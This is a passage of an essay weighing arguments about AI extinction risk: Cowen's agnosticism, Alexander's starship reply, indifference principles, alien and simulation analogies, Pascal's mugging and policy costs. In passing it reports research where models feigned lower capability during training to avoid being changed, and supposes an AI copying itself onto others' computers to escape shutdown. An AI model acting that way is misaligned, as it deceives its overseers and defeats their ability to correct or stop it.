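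Without the delay, we have to compare the time until the problem arrives with the time needed to solve it. Suppose making dangerous AI safe would take 30 years. We can wait if it is 300 years away, but we are already ten years late if it is 20 years away.

The view that powerful AI is a long way off was easier to defend when Ng wrote his answer. He pointed out that almost all the value of deep learning still came from supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples that people have labelled. Public models now complete tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. Even the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project expected powerful AI this century, so their low estimates of the risk didn't depend on a long delay. Carlsmith's argument also doesn't require AI systems to be sentient.

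A better argument, close to Ng's, is that work done too early may be wasted. Safety research on the image classifiers of 2016 may be of little use for agents that browse the web and write software. But this is a reason to choose research topics carefully, and the argument gets weaker as existing systems become more like the dangerous ones.

### Cowen's distant possibilities

In an essay that The Free Press reprinted from his blog, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) calls existential risk from AI "a distant possibility, just like every other future". He argues that nobody can foresee the long-term effects of AI, just as nobody foresaw those of the printing press or fossil fuels.

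In a reply on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander accuses Cowen of the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy", which is arguing that because we have no idea what will happen, everything will be fine. Alexander says he has trouble finding a strong version of Cowen's case, so he answers three possible versions.

One argument for assuming a very low risk from AI is that hardly anything ever threatens to kill all of humanity, so the burden is on others to make a strong case for danger, which nobody can do when the future is this uncertain. Alexander asks us to imagine that astronomers spot an alien starship 100 miles long heading for Earth. We would have no idea what was going to happen, but we wouldn't conclude that the ship was harmless. There is no base rate for such ships, and picking one for AI leads to "reference class tennis", in which each side proposes the comparison that favors its own conclusion.

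The second version is that there are perhaps 100 possible futures and we die in only one of them, so the risk is 1%. Alexander lists some ways the starship's visit could end: the aliens might want to share their technology, study us, convert us to their religion or buy uranium for their reactor. They might prefer Venus, or have died long ago and left an empty ship. By this reasoning, the risk would fall to 0.5% if he thought of 200 endings. He objects that this treats every ending as equally specific and equally likely. "The aliens want to study us" covers far more cases than "the aliens' religion requires them to give gingerbread to one civilisation every 555 galactic years".

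A pessimist could misuse the same method. She could list 99 ways for the aliens to kill us, one for each weapon they might use, add friendly aliens as the hundredth outcome, and get a risk of 99% by treating all the outcomes as equally likely. An estimate made this way mostly reflects which outcomes the author found easy to subdivide.

The third version is that if you can't prove a danger exists, you have to treat its probability as zero. Alexander's counterexample is the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, when doctors said there was no evidence that the new virus could spread between people. Nobody had done a study, so there was no evidence that it couldn't, either.

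These replies work against the versions they address, but Cowen's essay contains a stronger argument than those versions. He thinks it is easier to describe destruction ("boom!") than to describe how a complicated society would adapt and hold together, so the longer people think about a radically new technology, the more pessimistic they become, whether or not the pessimism is justified. If he is right, arguing yourself into fear is weak evidence of danger. Suppose that after months of thought, a clever person would find a persuasive story of doom 90% of the time if the risk were serious and 60% of the time if it weren't. Finding such a story would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, which would raise a 5% credence that the risk is serious to 7.3%.

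This is a good reason to discount one's own growing conviction, but it doesn't make the risk small. Cowen argues for "radical agnosticism", under which every specific scenario is unlikely. "An AI kills everyone with an engineered virus in March 2041" is unlikely, but "AI causes human extinction by 2100" covers every weapon, month and motive, so its probability is the combined probability of all those scenarios. His historical examples don't imply safety either. He says the printing press contributed to the wars of religion and gave us the writings of Lenin and Hitler, although he thinks it was well worth having.

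Cowen also argues that we can't stand still. He imagines someone asking whether we would board a plane if we were radically uncertain that it could land, and replies that the stability of recent decades is ending anyway, with or without AI. Even if he's right, travellers who have to leave can still choose between planes and ask for an inspection. Cowen partly agrees, since he supports alignment research and has funded some of it, so his position is more moderate than "it'll be fine".

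In *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), Cowen also thinks that people worried about AI need to make a more convincing case. This demand is reasonable but hard to reconcile with radical agnosticism. If nobody can foresee these futures, no case could be convincing. Anyone who asks for a better argument has to accept that some arguments about the future of AI are better than others.

### Whether total uncertainty means 50%

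Alexander ends with his rule that you should give a 50% probability to a statement you are totally uncertain about, such as "bloxors are greeblic", and adds that any other figure needs a specific argument. If he is right, Cowen can't infer "distant possibility" from "we have no idea".

The rule is a form of the principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to alternatives when we have no reason to favour any of them. Norton's *Problems for Probability* explains an old objection from the economist John Maynard Keynes. If you know nothing about the colour of a book's cover, you have no reason to favour red over not-red, so the probability that it is red is 50%. The same reasoning gives 50% for black and 50% for blue. These add up to 150%, which is impossible if the cover has only one colour. Someone who claimed to be totally uncertain about the future could make the same mistake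 by giving AI, nuclear war and an engineered virus a 50% chance each of being the cause of human extinction.

Norton shows that we can't always avoid this problem by dividing the possibilities as finely as we can and treating the smallest pieces as equally likely. Colours, for example, can be divided by either the wavelength or the frequency of their light. If equal ranges of wavelength are equally likely, equal ranges of frequency aren't, and we have no reason to prefer one measure to the other.

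The date of AGI presents the same problem. Suppose you know only that researchers will cover the remaining distance at a steady pace and take between 10 and 100 years. If every number of years is equally likely, the chance that they finish within 20 years is 10/90, or 11%. The same information also means that they will cover between 1% and 10% of the distance each year. To finish within 20 years, they must cover at least 5% a year, so if every pace is equally likely, the chance is 5/9, or 56%.

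A probability of 50% is sometimes right. In *Probability is in the Mind*, someone tells you that a coin is biased but not in which direction. Before you look at the first toss, you should give heads a probability of 50%, because any reason to expect heads is equally a reason to expect tails. Your knowledge that the two sides are on a par justifies this estimate. *On Having No Clue* makes the general point that you need a clue to decide how to divide up the possibilities, and that defending the division by saying its parts are equally likely is circular.

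"Bloxors are greeblic" is similar to a coin flip only while the words mean nothing to us. If we learn that "greeblic" is a colour, 50% is too high. We know what "AI causes human extinction by 2100" means, and we know a good deal about humans, computers and extinction, so nobody is totally uncertain about it in Alexander's sense. He reached his own estimate of 33% by thinking about the question, without using the rule.

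Norton concludes that a probability can't represent complete ignorance. If you know nothing about how two coins came to be on display, you should have the same attitude to "exactly one shows heads" as to "the first shows heads and the second tails", even though the first statement also covers the case where the first shows tails and the second heads. Giving the two statements equal probabilities would give that other case a probability of zero. Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, makes the related objection that indifference principles usually confuse risk with uncertainty. You face a risk when you know the odds, as with a fair coin, and uncertainty when you don't.

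Your buying and selling prices for a bet on the bloxors would probably be far apart, so a wide range of probabilities describes your position better than 50% does. Alexander is still right about Cowen, since complete ignorance doesn't justify a low number, but it doesn't justify 50% either.

### Aliens who have already set out

Alexander's starship is a good reply to the argument that we needn't worry because we can't know what will happen. It doesn't show that AI is dangerous, because in the story astronomers have already seen the ship. The danger from aliens is the chance that a ship comes multiplied by the chance that it kills us if it does. Alexander sets the first factor to 1, but it is normally so small that hardly anyone thinks about the second. For AI, Ord put the equivalent factors at 50% and 20%. The starship comparison is useful only for thinking about the 20%, because it assumes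 the arrival that Ord puts at 50%.

Several people who worry about AI have compared it to the arrival of aliens. In the computer scientist Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, as TIME retells it, an advanced alien civilisation emails humanity, "Be warned: we shall arrive in 30–50 years," and gets an automatic reply saying that humanity is out of the office. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, argues in *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton warns that We're Creating 'Alien Beings'* that we should be as concerned as if a telescope had shown us an alien invasion fleet. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who publicly resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, compares developing superintelligence to summoning an alien species, according to Punjabi Jagran's *'ਅਸੀਂ ਕਿਸੇ ਐਲੀਅਨ ਨੂੰ ਸੱਦਾ ਦੇ ਰਹੇ ਹਾਂ'* (2026).

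| Story | What it settles in advance | The open question about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander's starship | The ship is real and on its way | Will anyone build AI far more capable than us? |
| Russell's email | The aliens will come within 50 years | Will such AI arrive this century, and when? |
| Hinton's fleet | The aliens intend to invade | Would such AI do us harm? |
| Coxon's summoning | We don't understand the mind that will arrive | How well will we understand AI by then? |

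If the aliens in Russell's story had written only that they *may* arrive in 30 to 50 years, most people would still want somebody to answer the email. The story is therefore a good response to those who treat an uncertain date as a reason to do nothing. How much effort should go into the reply depends on how likely the aliens are to come and what they would do.

Hinton's comparison with an alien invasion fleet is harder to reconcile with his own estimate of the risk. He puts the chance that AI wipes us out at 10% to 20%, and says the figure means that "nobody's got a clue", except that the risk is more than 1% and less than 99%. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025) gives his estimate as a 20% chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years. Anyone who saw an *invasion* fleet would think the chance of an attack was far above 20%. A fleet of unknown purpose, with perhaps a 10%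 to 20% chance of being hostile, would match his view better and would still be extremely alarming.

Coxon's version has one advantage over the others because summoning is a choice. Russell's aliens are coming whatever we decide, whereas companies could stop building more capable AI. Russell spent the first half of his career helping to speed up what TIME calls the "metaphorical aliens". Developers also train AI models on human writing and reward the behaviour they want, while aliens would have evolved separately from us for billions of years. This might make AI much less alien than the word suggests. But a model can learn to talk like a person without acquiring human goals, so this training doesn't settle Coxon's question.

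### Six features side by side

These stories mostly go wrong by borrowing a feature from one claim and applying it to another. Here is how the claims compare on six features:

| Feature | AI catastrophe | Hostile alien arrival | Simulation hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known causal route | Partly: companies are trying to build the systems, but people dispute how control would fail | None: nobody has found any aliens | None: the case rests on counting observers |
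| Evidence arriving | Every month, mostly about what AI can do | Rarely, and mostly searches that find nothing | Almost none |
| Deadline | Usually 2100 or earlier | Possible to set, but nothing makes this century special | None |
| Human control over the outcome | A great deal in principle | Very little | None over whether it is true |
| Agreement among specialists | Little | Few specialists, who mostly study other questions | Little |
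| Possibility of resolution | By the deadline, though nobody would be left to record an extinction | By the deadline, with the same problem | Only if the simulators reveal themselves |

The first three rows explain why worried writers find the alien comparison too favourable to sceptics. In *The Problem* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit long associated with Yudkowsky, expects an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. Its researchers would be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away. They may be wrong, but companies say they are trying to build what the researchers describe, and we will find out fairly soon whether the timing was right. Nobody has similar grounds for predicting the date of an alien invasion.

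The row on specialists gives sceptics more support. In the XPT, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less, so the estimates of the middle half span a factor of nearly 50. Published credences in the simulation hypothesis range from 0.1% to almost 50%, a factor of almost 500. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that specialists' estimates of AI risk vary widely. In that respect, the simulation hypothesis is a better comparison than an alien landing, which hardly any specialist expects.

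No row in the table establishes how likely a catastrophe is. A known causal route makes a catastrophe easier to take seriously, but human control could make it more or less likely, depending on how people use that control.

When a comparison is used only to refute a general rule, it hardly matters how closely it resembles AI. One absurd forecast is enough to show that putting a number on a claim doesn't make it credible, just as the example of a frightening starship shows that not knowing what something will do doesn't make it safe. An alien arrival is also a fair comparison for the narrower question of how people would cope with something much more capable than they are, as long as we remember that people can train AI systems but couldn't train the aliens.

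Nuclear weapons or engineered viruses may be better comparisons than aliens or simulations for judging how large the risk from AI is. People make those too, we know roughly how they could kill us, and governments can do something about them. The XPT's superforecasters thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to drive humanity extinct, and examining why is probably more useful than asking whether AI is like an alien.

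The comparison fails most clearly when it is used to argue about which risks to ignore. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that governments don't worry much about alien invasions. That is sensible, because an invasion is extremely unlikely and a government could do little about it, but neither reason obviously applies to AI. People can also ignore the simulation hypothesis while accepting the 20% probability that some philosophers give it, since they would do much the same things if it were true. A sceptic therefore can't use their lack of worry to show that a 10% risk from AI isn't worth worrying about.

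It also helps to ask which aliens somebody means. Turchin isn't worried about an invasion but lists living in a simulation created by aliens among the biggest risks connected with them. Aliens who create simulations belong in the right-hand column of the table.

### A substitution test

A quick way to check an argument about AI risk is to replace "AI" with "aliens" or "a simulation". If the argument is just as convincing afterwards, it doesn't depend on anything specific to AI. The argument may still be right, but it can't by itself be a reason to worry more, or less, about AI than about aliens or a simulation.

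To argue for concern about AI, Hinton asks how many examples we know of "more intelligent things being controlled by much less intelligent things", as quoted by Heren in *'Godfather of AI' warns 'alien superintelligence' could replace humans*. He adds that it would be easy to persuade a group of three-year-olds to hand over power by promising them free candy for a week. His argument applies equally well to visiting aliens, who could presumably persuade us in a similar way. It also applies to the people running a simulation, whom we certainly don't control.

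The argument supports only the claim that if something much more intelligent than us turns up, we may not be able to control it. The chance that aliens will turn up is tiny, but whether companies will build such an AI is an open question, and the evidence on it has to come from outside this argument.

Other parts of Hinton's case apply only to AI and don't work if we substitute aliens. He cites research in which models pretended to be less capable during training so that people would let them stay as capable as they were. This has no equivalent for aliens, because nobody trains them. Hinton's answer to his own question about control also depends on the fact that people make AI. He thinks we should build strong maternal instincts into it, because a mother caring for her baby is the only example we have of a more powerful being looking after a weaker one.

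A resemblance to science fiction is very weak evidence about whether an idea is true, yet many people dismiss AI risk because of it. Coxon accepts the resemblance, saying in CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026) that AI development "doesn't look that different" from *Terminator*. The same objection would be just as convincing against aliens or a simulation, because films have covered both. It would also have been just as convincing against Moon landings and video calls, which appeared in fiction before they were real.

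A stronger sceptical argument is that companies will withdraw a model that behaves badly because customers won't pay for it. This argument applies to AI but not to aliens, and we can check it by looking at how companies have responded to misbehaving models so far.

The substitute has to match the original scenario. If an argument concerns human extinction caused by AI by 2100, the substitute should be the arrival of hostile aliens by 2100, not microbes in another galaxy or an alien ship that astronomers have already seen. Otherwise the test brings back the hidden premises it is supposed to expose.

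An argument can also pass the test and still be weak. "We can always unplug it" passes because it applies to AI and not to an alien fleet, but unplugging a system does little good if it has already copied itself onto other people's computers.

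## Deciding what a small probability justifies

Once you have decided how likely AI is to cause human extinction, you still have to decide what to do about it. In the seventeenth century the philosopher Blaise Pascal argued that you should believe in God even if you think God's existence very unlikely, because the possible reward is infinite. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, see similar reasoning behind the view that AI should be society's top priority. If extinction would prevent every life that might ever exist, the loss is so large that any probability above zero seems to outweigh everything else. By the same argument, we would have to worry about alien invasions and about simulators switching us off.

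### Pascal's mugging

In standard decision theory, the best option is the one with the highest expected value, found by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Infinite rewards make this sum useless for comparing options, because any number of rival gods could each offer one. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) showed that finite numbers cause trouble too. In his example, a stranger threatens to use magic powers from outside our simulated world to kill more people than there are atoms in the universe unless paid five dollars. A number that size takes only a few symbols to write, so the stranger can increase the threat much faster than the story becomes less believable. Yudkowsky would rather doubt his grasp of rationality than pay, but he could not satisfactorily explain what was wrong with paying.

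Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal’s mugging*, turned the problem into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, whose contents are worth one happy day to him. In return, the mugger promises to use magic to give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal puts the chance that he will deliver at one in 10 quadrillion, so the expected gain is

(10^18 × 10^-16) − 1 = 99 happy days,

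and Pascal hands over the wallet. If he had trusted the mugger a thousand times less, the mugger could have promised a thousand times more.

One reader of Yudkowsky's post replied that the stranger might just as easily kill those people *because* you paid, so the two possibilities cancel out. Another answered that people keep their word more often than chance, and with stakes this large, even a tiny imbalance is enough to decide whether you should pay. In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, Hiller and Hasan (2023) propose a "many muggers" solution that keeps classical decision theory, but other philosophers think the theory has to change.

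### Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, argues that we should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, describes several proposed thresholds. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose one in 10,000, his figure for the chance that a 56-year-old man dies within a day, because reasonable people ignore that risk. His contemporary Condorcet chose one in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old's and a 37-year-old's chance of dying within a day. Monton thinks the threshold is partly up to each person. His own is about one in 2 quadrillion, because he treats 50 tails in a row from a fair coin as something that won't happen.

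Any such rule must specify what counts as a single possibility. The 0.38% that the XPT's superforecasters gave for AI extinction by 2100 is far above Buffon's threshold. Spread evenly over 78 years, it comes to about one in 7.5 million per day, which is below both his threshold and Condorcet's. Someone who considered each day separately could therefore ignore the risk every day, even though the total is far above Buffon's threshold. Kosonen considers a better version of the rule, which ranks outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extreme ends of the ranking. This version adds together the probabilities of all the ways of going extinct, so the risk stays above any reasonable threshold.

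### The case against every threshold

In philosophy, "fanaticism" is the view that even the tiniest chance of a prize is better than a guaranteed modest benefit if the prize is large enough. Wilkinson (*In defence of fanaticism*) admits that this is very counterintuitive but argues that rejecting it is worse.

Kosonen's *Expected Value Fanaticism* illustrates one of the arguments with a story. You have a year to live, and the devil offers you ten happy years instead, with a 99.9% chance of success and immediate death otherwise. He then offers a hundred years for a chance 0.1% lower, and keeps making offers on the same terms, each with ten times as many years as the last. Every trade looks good, but after 50,000 of them your chance of success is below one in 10^21. If you set a probability threshold, you will stop before then, but you will have to refuse one particular trade that looks just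 as good as the one before it.

You could also resist the mugger by capping how much value can count, but the importance of saving lives today would then depend on how close the world already is to the cap, and therefore on how many people lived happily in ancient Egypt. Wilkinson finds this absurd and argues that everyone who rejects fanaticism faces some version of the problem.

Monton replies that you only live once. Maximising expected value works over a long enough series of gambles, but nobody lives long enough to expect a one-in-a-quadrillion chance to come up. Wilkinson grants that this argument has some force for a person planning her own life, but he thinks it has less in ethics, because so many people make moral decisions that some of their long shots will succeed. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, also concludes that we can't fully satisfy our intuitions against fanaticism.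 Kosonen points out, however, that some of the attractive principles behind the arguments for fanaticism contradict each other. I don't think either side has won, but the dispute matters for AI only if the probability of catastrophe is extremely small.

### Where the estimates for AI lie

Lewis (2023), in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, suggests that the charge of Pascal's mugging fails for any risk of one in a million or more, because we routinely guard against risks that small and don't consider it a mugging. For example, pilots train for engine failures, though he estimates that they cause a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million.

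The table multiplies various probabilities by the 8 billion people now alive, ignoring future generations:

| Probability | What it represents | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | AI extinction by 2100, XPT experts | 240 million |
| 0.38% | AI extinction by 2100, XPT superforecasters | 30 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | Buffon's threshold | 800,000 |
| 1 in a million | Lewis's threshold | 8,000 |
| 1 in 13 million | Hostile alien arrival by 2100, if it killed everyone | 600 |
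| 1 in 2 quadrillion | Monton's threshold | 0.000004 |
| 1 in 10 quadrillion | Bostrom's mugger | 0.0000008 |

An expected figure of 30 million deaths is an average over a large chance of no deaths and a small chance of about 8 billion, not a prediction that 30 million people will die.

Both XPT medians for 2100 are far above every threshold in the table. The superforecasters' median for AI extinction by 2030, 0.0001%, equals Lewis's threshold. The charge of Pascal's mugging therefore doesn't apply to someone who accepts one of the estimates for 2100, though she may be wrong to accept it. The charge does apply to someone who says that a one in 10^20 chance would be enough to justify action because the future could contain so many people.

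Some arguments do rely on those numbers. Kosonen cites an estimate of 10^24 future lives, on which lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth as much as saving 10^16 people. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), a stranger in a pub exploits this kind of reasoning. He says that a secret group is preparing a deadly disease, and that the brewery that makes his favourite ale is developing a vaccine but can't pay its electricity bill, so you can save humanity by buying him a pint. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* gives two reasons to distrust such arguments. People are very bad at thinking about chances of one in a sextillion, and anyone who takes them seriously has to consider countless other remote possibilities, such as that delaying a stranger on his way home will change which child he conceives.

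### The chance of making a difference

A high risk alone doesn't justify an action. *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, a 2026 forum post, describes a scenario in which God will toss a coin at the end of time to send everyone to heaven or hell. A stranger in an alley offers to rig the toss in exchange for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but you should still keep your wallet, because the chance that the stranger can affect the coin is minuscule.

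If p is the probability of extinction and f is the fraction of it that an action removes, the expected number of lives saved is

8 billion × p × f.

| Chance of AI extinction | If an action cuts it by a tenth | If an action cuts it by a ten-thousandth |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 24 million | 24,000 |
| 0.38% | 3 million | 3,000 |
| 1 in a million | 800 | 0.8 |

These figures count only people alive today, and the largest is 30 million times the smallest. A costly policy could be an obvious bargain at the top left figure and a waste of money at the bottom right one. Adding trillions of future people would multiply every figure by the same amount, which would make all the actions look worthwhile without providing any evidence that they would work.

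The fraction f can also be negative. Narayanan and Kapoor think restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. If a restriction has a 60% chance of cutting the risk by a tenth and a 40% chance of raising it by a tenth, the expected cut is only 2% of the risk.

Individuals face a harder question than governments. Suppose 10,000 researchers together cut the superforecasters' 0.38% extinction risk by a tenth. That gives them about a one in 2,600 chance of preventing extinction, but each person's average share is one in 26 million, below Lewis's threshold. If they all declined to do the work for that reason, they would fail to save 3 million lives in expectation. Lewis makes a similar point about voting, since a single vote is very unlikely to decide a large election. One commenter on the forum post argues that the charge of Pascal's mugging fails when many small actions add up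 to a substantial change. This reply works only if the actions do add up, and 10,000 people may achieve no more than one if nobody knows how to make AI safer.

### Asteroids

Governments already spend money on the very small risk that an asteroid or comet causes human extinction. Ord's 2020 estimate, which Kosonen cites, is a one in a million chance of an existential catastrophe from such an impact in the next hundred years. For extinction alone, Kosonen gives a chance of about one in 150 million that an asteroid at least 10 kilometres across hits the Earth this century, and at least a 1% chance that such an impact kills everyone, which makes the risk about one in 15 billion.

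NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) requests $304.2 million for planetary defence, including $266.3 million for NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will look for dangerous asteroids. The American Geophysical Union (2026) reports that a congressional committee later backed $283.7 million for the telescope to keep its launch on schedule. According to The Space Review, the mission costs $1.2 billion and could launch as early as autumn 2027.

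If we treat Ord's one in a million as the chance that everyone dies, the expected toll is 80 deaths a year. Removing that risk entirely for $304 million a year would cost $3.8 million per life saved. With the one in 15 billion estimate, the cost would be about $57 billion per life, which no government would knowingly pay. So the risk of extinction alone may not justify the budget. Congress also wants NASA to find at least 90% of nearby objects 140 metres or more across, and a 140-metre object could destroy a city but not humanity. Asteroid defence is therefore a good precedent for spending public money on an improbable disaster, but a weaker one for spending it on a tiny chance of extinction.

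The arithmetic for AI is more favourable if we accept the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, which amounts to about 390,000 expected deaths a year until 2100. A programme that removed a thousandth of the risk would save 390 expected lives a year. At $3.8 million per life, it would be worth about $1.5 billion a year.

Asteroid spending is nevertheless easier to defend in public. Building telescopes doesn't require anyone to close a business. Astronomers can also derive the risk from observed impacts and a physical model, and Narayanan and Kapoor explain that nuclear test data help show how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. No comparable data or model supports the 0.38% figure.

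It is also much clearer what would happen if we did nothing about asteroids. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay points out that asteroids arrive whatever people do, so we can estimate the risk without a defence and then work out how much a defence would reduce it. AI has no such baseline, because companies already try to make their systems controllable to satisfy customers who want products that follow instructions. It is therefore hard to say how much of the risk a new safety policy would remove. The reader concludes that this makes p useless, but I think it only makes f harder to estimate. We also can't observe how many crimes there would be without police, but we can still ask whether hiring more officers would help.

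### Simulators and messages to aliens

Even a large probability doesn't justify action if no action would change it. On the earlier assumptions, which gave a 6% risk that our simulation is shut down by 2100, the simulation hypothesis implies 480 million expected deaths. But nobody knows what would make a shutdown less likely. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post observes that typing "QWERTYUIOP" might cause enormous suffering in the simulators' world, but as with the dropped pencil, not typing it could be just as dangerous. Greene advises avoiding experiments that might reveal a simulation, which is the nearest thing to a precaution, but even that depends on a guess about what the simulators want.

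Broadcasting powerful messages to possible aliens is a different case, because we can choose not to do it. Suppose a broadcast has one chance in 100 million of bringing a hostile force that kills everyone. That is 80 expected deaths. By staying silent we give up only an experiment that might not get a reply for centuries, so even a weak reason to expect more harm than help could be enough. Halting AI development would mean giving up far more, including whatever medicines and income the technology would have produced. Justifying a halt therefore takes a much higher credence in catastrophe, or a much larger reduction in the risk.

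### What a state can justify to its citizens

Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection is that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This objection doesn't depend on the probabilities being small. They don't mind if a company relies on a forecast of human extinction from AI. But they think a government that restricts open models, which anyone can download, owes an explanation to the people and firms who must give something up for everyone else's sake. In their view, nobody can explain why the estimate should be 1% instead of 0.01%, although the difference is between 80 million expected deaths and 800,000.

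They place the burden of proof on whoever wants the restriction. But AI developers may also be exposing people to a danger they never agreed to. Governments usually ask the manufacturer of a new drug or aircraft to show that it is safe, rather than asking the public to prove that it is unsafe. On that view, AI developers have to justify a low estimate of the risk. Which side bears the burden depends on whether you see building powerful AI mainly as a freedom or as a hazard to others, and a better forecast wouldn't settle that.

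Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that suit a range of risk estimates and are on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible. Protecting AI systems from theft might be one, since it would also stop ordinary criminals. Another of their readers accepts this but replies that policies should also be helpful if the risk is high, and that one that is ideal at 0.01% may be far too weak at 10%. The reader also asks how they can be confident that restrictions would increase the risk if forecasts about it are so unreliable.

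Declining to give a number doesn't avoid relying on one. Suppose a restriction would halve the risk of AI extinction, at a cost that society considers as bad as 100,000 deaths. It is worthwhile if

8 billion × p × 0.5 > 100,000,

which means p is above one in 40,000. A government that weighs costs against expected deaths and rejects the restriction is acting as if p were lower than that, whether or not it says so. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a government may reject it for a different reason, namely that it has no right to impose the cost. That is a coherent position, but then their objection is to the restriction and not to the forecast, and they would have to say whether it still holds at 10%.

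A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus defends using such estimates in policy, pointing out that "negligible" is also a claim about probability, and a vaguer one than a number. The site's estimate of the probability that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, while some commentators were still ruling out an invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February. This shows that numbers can be useful for an event without a clear reference class, though the Ukraine question resolved within weeks and a question about AI extinction won't.

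The manager also imagines two people, one who puts the risk from AI at one in a million and another who puts it at 10%. Both would become more worried if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The first gives such an attack a 1% chance and would raise her estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. Those figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand already implies a current estimate of at least one in 100,000, ten times what she started with. Nobody could have caught the mistake if she had said only that the risk was "negligible" and that an attack would make her "more concerned".
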